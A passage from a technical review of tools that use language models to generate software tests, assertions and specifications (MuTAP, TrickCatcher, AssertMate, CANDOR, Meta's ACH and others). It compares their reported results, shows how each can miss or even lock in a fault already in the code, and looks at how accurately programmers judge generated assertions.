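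In a smaller model, removing the reward for rejecting wrong outputs made the specifications weaker. Removing the reward for verification instead led the model to reject more wrong outputs, but fewer of its specifications verified than before training. The researchers didn't report a version without the penalty for empty specifications, so the penalty's separate effect is unknown.

SpecRL obtains its "right" outputs by running the program, so it can't reward a specification for stating an intent that differs from the code. With the faulty `fee`, the "right" output for an order of 50 would be 5, and a fee of 0 could be one of the wrong outputs. The shop's actual rule wouldn't verify and would score 0.20, while a specification that made shipping free only above 50 would score 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure completeness relative to the program. The same limit applies to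 Spec-Harness when its pairs come from running the existing code, as they did in the experiments. A team looking for faults should therefore take the pairs from the requirement.

### When a specification is worth its cost

A specification is most useful when the code may already be wrong and the rule is easier to state than to implement. For sorting, the postcondition is that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, which is much shorter than most sorting programs and doesn't depend on how they work. For `fee`, the postcondition is as long as the function, so it saves no effort and its writer can easily repeat a mistake made in the function. It may still be worth having if a wrong fee would be expensive, because a tool can check thousands of orders against it without anyone working out each expected value.

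Most teams will probably do best to start with a sentence or two describing the result, plus a few boundary examples. The description gives the model something other than the code to work from, and the examples can test any postcondition it writes. Teams that only want regression tests for code they already trust usually don't need either.

Formal proof makes sense for small, important functions with stable rules. In the Dafny experiment, running both models cost only about 8 cents per attempt, and successful programs needed two attempts on average. Preparing code for a prover and finding someone who can read the specification cost more. In a trial with seven master's students who had six weeks' experience of Dafny, a tool based on this research raised the share of tasks completed from 42% to 86% and cut the average time from 11 minutes to 6. The tasks came with tests that already contained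 the right answers, which someone at a company would still have to supply.

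## Checks that need no written specification

Many projects have no specification to check assertions against, and running the tests is a poor substitute. In the studies Chu and colleagues reviewed, sending error messages back to the model helped it write tests that run, but the effect on whether the assertions were correct varied. A team can also show the model mutants that its tests missed, compare the program with other versions, combine several of the model's answers, or ask a person. None of these checks needs a formal specification, although some of the tools give the model a short description of the program and would probably do worse without it.

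### Mutation feedback

A mutant that survives every test is an example of a fault the tests would miss. *Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing* (Moradi Dakhel, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) describes MuTAP, a Python tool that uses surviving mutants as prompts.

1. The model sees the program, without a description of its purpose, and writes tests.
2. MuTAP fixes syntax errors and runs the program on each test's inputs. If an expected value differs from the program's output, MuTAP replaces it with that output.
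3. It runs the tests on mutants of the program.
4. It shows the model one surviving mutant, explains that the tests can't detect the fault in it, and asks for a new test.
5. It repeats this until no mutant survives or the model has seen all the survivors. It then removes assertions that don't raise the mutation score.

If the only test of `fee` is `fee(10) >= 0`, a mutant that returns 6 instead of 5 passes it. A model given this mutant can write `fee(10) == 5`, which the mutant fails. Coverage can't prompt this improvement, because both assertions execute the same statements.

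Mutation feedback raised Llama 2's average mutation score on HumanEval from 85% to 94%. Pynguin, a search-based tool for Python, scored 66%. On 1,710 faulty student programs, MuTAP's tests detected the fault in 95%, compared with 88% without mutation feedback and 68% for Pynguin. In both experiments, however, the tools generated their tests from correct reference solutions, so the results show how well the tests would catch later mistakes, not mistakes already in the code.

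If the original code has a bug, the same steps can make the tests worse. Suppose the tests are `fee(60) == 0` and `fee(10) == 5`, and a mutant changes the comparison in `fee`.

| Starting code | Surviving mutant | Test that kills it | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `total >= 50` (correct) | `total > 50` | `fee(50) == 0` | protects the boundary |
| `total > 50` (faulty) | `total >= 50` | `fee(50) == 5` | enforces the fault |

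The two versions of `fee` differ only for an order of exactly 50, so any test that passes on the faulty code and kills the mutant must accept a fee of 5 for that order and reject a fee of 0. If the model writes the correct assertion `fee(50) == 0`, MuTAP changes the 0 to 5. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues call this step "intended behavior repair", but the tool takes the intended behaviour only from the program itself. The original tests missed the fault. After the feedback, the tests fail if the fault is corrected, even though their mutation score has risen.

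Meta's tool ACH also relies on the assumption that the existing code is correct. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes its use against privacy bugs. A model receives an example of an earlier bug and writes a mutant with a similar one. A second prompt is used to check whether the mutant behaves differently from the existing code. The model then writes a test meant to fail on the mutant and pass on the existing code, which is described in the prompt as the "original correct class". ACH keeps the test only if it does both.

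ACH produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes, and 277 of the tests (49%) added no line coverage. A filter that required new coverage would have discarded all 277, even though each one caught a mutant that the existing tests had missed.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. A quarter of the ACH mutants that built and passed the existing tests had code identical to the original. A tool can easily filter out identical code, but it shouldn't rely on a model to decide when a mutant is impossible to kill. In *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025) let GPT-4o-mini declare mutants equivalent to the original, and most of those declarations were wrong.

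They also compared simple retries with a more elaborate method, in which the model states a hypothesis about the mutant and runs experiments to test it. The two methods produced about equally good tests, but the elaborate one cost more. For 999 mutants of the Python project flake8, one attempt per mutant cost $0.52 in total, up to ten attempts cost $5.40, and the hypothesis method cost $7.72.

Like coverage, mutation feedback also misses required code that nobody wrote, because there is nothing to mutate.

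### Comparing versions of a program

Differential testing compares the results of two programs that should do the same job. If the results differ and only one result is acceptable, at least one of the programs is wrong. Unlike mutation feedback, differential testing can expose a fault that is already in the code.

*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TrickCatcher, which looks for faults in programs that pass their existing tests. One such program should check whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in any order, but it only checks whether they add up to 17. It passes all four of its tests but wrongly accepts 5, 4 and 8.

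TrickCatcher works in four steps.

1. A model reads a description of the problem and the program, and repairs any bug it finds. Repeating this produces several versions.
2. The tool discards versions that fail the existing tests.
3. The model writes a script that generates valid inputs.
4. The tool runs these inputs on the original program and the other versions. If any version disagrees with the original, the most common of the differing results becomes the expected value.

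The last step ignores versions that agree with the original, even if they are in the majority, because a model given the program often copies its faults. Suppose four of five new versions of the faulty `fee` keep `>` and one uses `>=`. For an order of 50, a majority vote would give 5 and miss the fault. TrickCatcher selects 0 and writes the test `fee(50) == 0`, which reveals the fault.

But one bad version can make TrickCatcher raise a false alarm about correct code. For example, if the original and four versions use `>=` and one version uses `>`, TrickCatcher writes `fee(50) == 5`. In tests on correct programs, the average number of false alarms rose from 2.6 with two versions to 5.0 with ten. For a rival method that used majority voting, false alarms caused by wrong expected values fell from 14.0 to 1.7 over the same range. However, that method raised about 26 more false alarms from invalid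 inputs, while TrickCatcher raised none of these.

The next table gives the results with GPT-3.5 and ten versions of each program. Recall is the share of faults the tool found, precision is the share of its alarms that pointed to real faults, and F1 combines the two.

| Faulty programs | Recall | Precision | F1 | Best baseline F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 251 in C++, by people | 29% | 70% | 41% | 25% |
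| 115 in Python, by people | 29% | 78% | 42% | 36% |
| 151 in Python, by AI | 37% | 83% | 51% | 45% |

Liu and colleagues report a larger gain for the AI-written programs because they compare TrickCatcher with majority voting, which scored 36%, rather than with asking the model to repair the program, which scored 45%. The precision figures come only from faulty programs, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in a project where most code is correct.

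Much of TrickCatcher's precision comes from the input script. When the model wrote inputs directly, 40% were invalid. Using the script instead raised precision on the C++ programs from 47% to 70%.

Differential testing fails when every version contains the same mistake. If all the versions of `fee` use `>`, they all return 5 for an order of 50, and TrickCatcher discards the input. This is a serious risk when one model writes every version from the same description and the same faulty program. If the description says "free shipping from 50" and the model reads "from" as "above", it may make that mistake in every version, and generating more versions would not expose it. Using different models helps only if they do not all misread the description in the same way.

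A version can supply a correct expected value that reveals a fault without being correct for every input. Between 15% and 23% of the versions that did so had faults for other inputs.

### Combining several answers

A cheaper way to get a second opinion is to ask for several assertions instead of several programs. Suppose a model gives the right expected value 70% of the time, and a tool takes the majority of three answers. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two answers are right is:

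3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784

If the errors are independent, a majority vote of three answers raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, and a vote of eleven would raise it to 92%. If the errors are fully shared, the answers are all right or all wrong, so accuracy stays at 70% however many there are.

Real errors are probably partly correlated. Suppose the model always misreads 20% of the tasks in the same way and is right 87.5% of the time on the rest, which still gives 70% overall. Three votes raise accuracy to 77%, and no number of votes can raise it above 80%.

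Voting can reduce accuracy when most answers are wrong. In the experiment by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 47% of the tests were correct when the prompt contained faulty code. If each test independently had a 47% chance of being correct, a majority of three would be right 45.5% of the time.

#### AssertMate

AssertMate, the tool that detected 46% of bugs in the earlier comparison, combines answers from three prompts. It first analyses the code to choose what to check, such as a returned value or an object's contents. The model then completes the test as ordinary code under one prompt, sees a similar test as an example under another, and reasons step by step under the third. AssertMate generates five answers from each prompt and keeps the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. If the three kept answers differ, AssertMate uses a separate prompt to choose one.

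Wang, Han and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately and tried other ways to combine the answers:

| Version | Compiled | Passed | Bugs detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code completion only | 52.0% | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Similar test only | 61.5% | 41.8% | 35.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 70.7% | 46.6% | 41.1% |
| All three, with voting | 75.3% | 44.7% | 37.5% |
| All three, with debate | 73.5% | 53.3% | 45.5% |
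| All three, with a judge (AssertMate) | 76.8% | 60.1% | 46.3% |
| AssertMate without choosing what to check | 12.5% | 10.3% | 0% |

Voting detected fewer bugs than step-by-step reasoning alone. For 14 of the 112 bugs, only one of the three prompts produced an assertion that exposed the bug, and voting discarded that assertion. The judge could keep such an assertion. Debate, in which the model revises its answer to each prompt after seeing its other answers, detected almost as many bugs but used 3.7 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

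The judge raised the best single prompt's bug detection by 5 points, but choosing what to check made a much bigger difference. Adding that step to ChatAssert raised its bug detection from 37% to 48%, slightly above AssertMate's. The figures for this version should be treated with some caution, because its reported pass rate is higher than its compilation rate, which is impossible. Even so, using several prompts probably explains only part of AssertMate's advantage over ChatAssert.

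A better model also helped more than the judge did. Replacing AssertMate's 7-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter coding model raised bug detection to 58%. A reasoning model of the same size as the coding model reached only 46%, so size wasn't the only factor.

#### CANDOR

*Hallucination to Consensus* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CANDOR, which divides the work among models with different roles. Some write Java tests from the source code, with tentative expected values. Another extracts requirements from an informal description of the program. A panel of reasoning models checks each tentative value against those requirements, and a final model combines their judgements and corrects the assertion.

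In one example, the function should cube any number whose list position is a multiple of 4 but not of 3, and then return a total, but the faulty code never cubes anything. For the list 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, counting positions from 0, the code returns 2 instead of 8. A model given only the code may assert that the result is 2, and the panel can use the description to correct that assertion.

For both correct and faulty code, CANDOR's assertions were correct at least 21.1 percentage points more often than those of TOGLL, an older tool that trains a smaller model to write assertions. Much of that gap could come from CANDOR's stronger models, so the experiments that removed one part of CANDOR at a time are more informative. Removing the panel reduced correctness by at least 6.7 points, and removing the model that extracts requirements reduced it by at least 0.7 points.

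Even the 6.7 points may not measure the value of having several opinions, because CANDOR also uses the panel to compare the assertions with the description. The programs were coding exercises with fairly complete descriptions. If a description omits the disputed case, every panel member lacks the same information, so their agreement is weak evidence that the assertion is correct.

### How well people judge assertions

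Many tools leave the final decision to a human reviewer. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* tested how reliable that decision is with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant judged ten generated postconditions from a set covering 26 short HumanEval functions, with one correct and one incorrect postcondition per function. Participants saw the function and its documentation, and the researchers told them to assume that the code was correct.

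Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the postcondition was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted accuracy.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. Of the participants who saw the correct postcondition, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. The incorrect version looked plausible but failed if the first list contained a repeated element.

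If 10 of every 100 assertions were wrong, reviewers with these accuracy rates would accept about 67 of the 90 correct assertions and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall only from 10% to 7% among the accepted assertions, and about five in six of the rejected assertions would be correct. At the participants' average of 134 seconds per question, reviewing all 100 would take nearly four hours.

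Unit-test assertions may be easier to judge than postconditions, because an assertion such as `fee(50) == 5` covers one input, while a postcondition must hold for every input. But the participants had clear documentation and small functions, which reviewers in a real project may lack. The postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and mistakes by newer models might be easier or harder to notice.

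Generated comments explaining the postconditions didn't improve participants' accuracy overall, even when the comments were exactly right. Participants were right 54% of the time when a comment left out part of what the postcondition required, and 63% of the time when there was no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. Participants were also more confident with incomplete comments (4.25 out of 5) than with none (3.99).

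In a follow-up study, ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud. When they judged a postcondition wrong, they usually worked through a specific input on which it would fail, often to confirm an earlier suspicion. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of their 50 judgements, and 7 of those were wrong. A tool might therefore help by supplying a concrete input and result, although the study didn't test this.

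Improved coverage can influence whether reviewers accept a test, but it doesn't show that the test's assertions are correct. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* reports that engineers at Meta were more likely to accept tests they considered irrelevant to the purpose if those tests also improved coverage. Messenger engineers accepted 90% of ACH's tests and WhatsApp engineers accepted 56%, even though the WhatsApp engineers rated slightly more of their tests as relevant to privacy. Foster and colleagues suggest that team culture may explain the difference.

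### Asking about tests that fail

Reviewers can't investigate a possible bug if the tool has already discarded the failing test. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tests when an engineer proposes a code change. These tests pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. Each has detected a change in behaviour, which may be intended or a mistake.

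The most effective method had a model infer the purpose of the change and list ways it could go wrong. It then turned those risks into mutants of the old version and wrote tests to kill them. For 7.9% of the changes it generated tests for, at least one test failed on the new version. The figure was 3.6% for Meta's coverage-based tool when its tests were not required to add coverage, as they usually are.

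Most of these failures were false alarms, so the system used language models and fixed rules to rank them. For example, the rules gave less weight to failures that probably came from a broken mock, and more to changes in behaviour when the engineer had meant only to reorganise the code. Discarding the failures that the language models rated lowest reduced the work for human reviewers by about 70%. Becker and colleagues believe this lost no real bugs, but they didn't verify every discarded case.

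The reviewers then contacted the engineers who wrote 41 changes. They described the change in behaviour and asked whether it was expected, instead of first asking the engineers to read a test. If someone accidentally changed `>=` to `>` in the correct `fee`, the message might be: "An order of 50 used to ship free and now costs 5 to ship. Is that expected?" Eight of the 41 messages (20%) led to confirmed bugs, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

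The 20% applies to alarms that had passed the automatic ranking and a human check, so the rate among all failing tests would be much lower. The system also selected changes it rated as risky, which may explain why half of the confirmed bugs were serious.

This method can't find a fault that was already in the old version, because the behaviour hasn't changed. A tool could show reviewers a similar question about any failing test: "The test expected an order of 50 to ship free, but the code charges 5. Which is right?" None of these studies measured whether such questions make reviewers more accurate. But someone who knows the shop's rule could answer this one without reading any code. They would never see the question if the tool had deleted the test or changed its expected value to 5.
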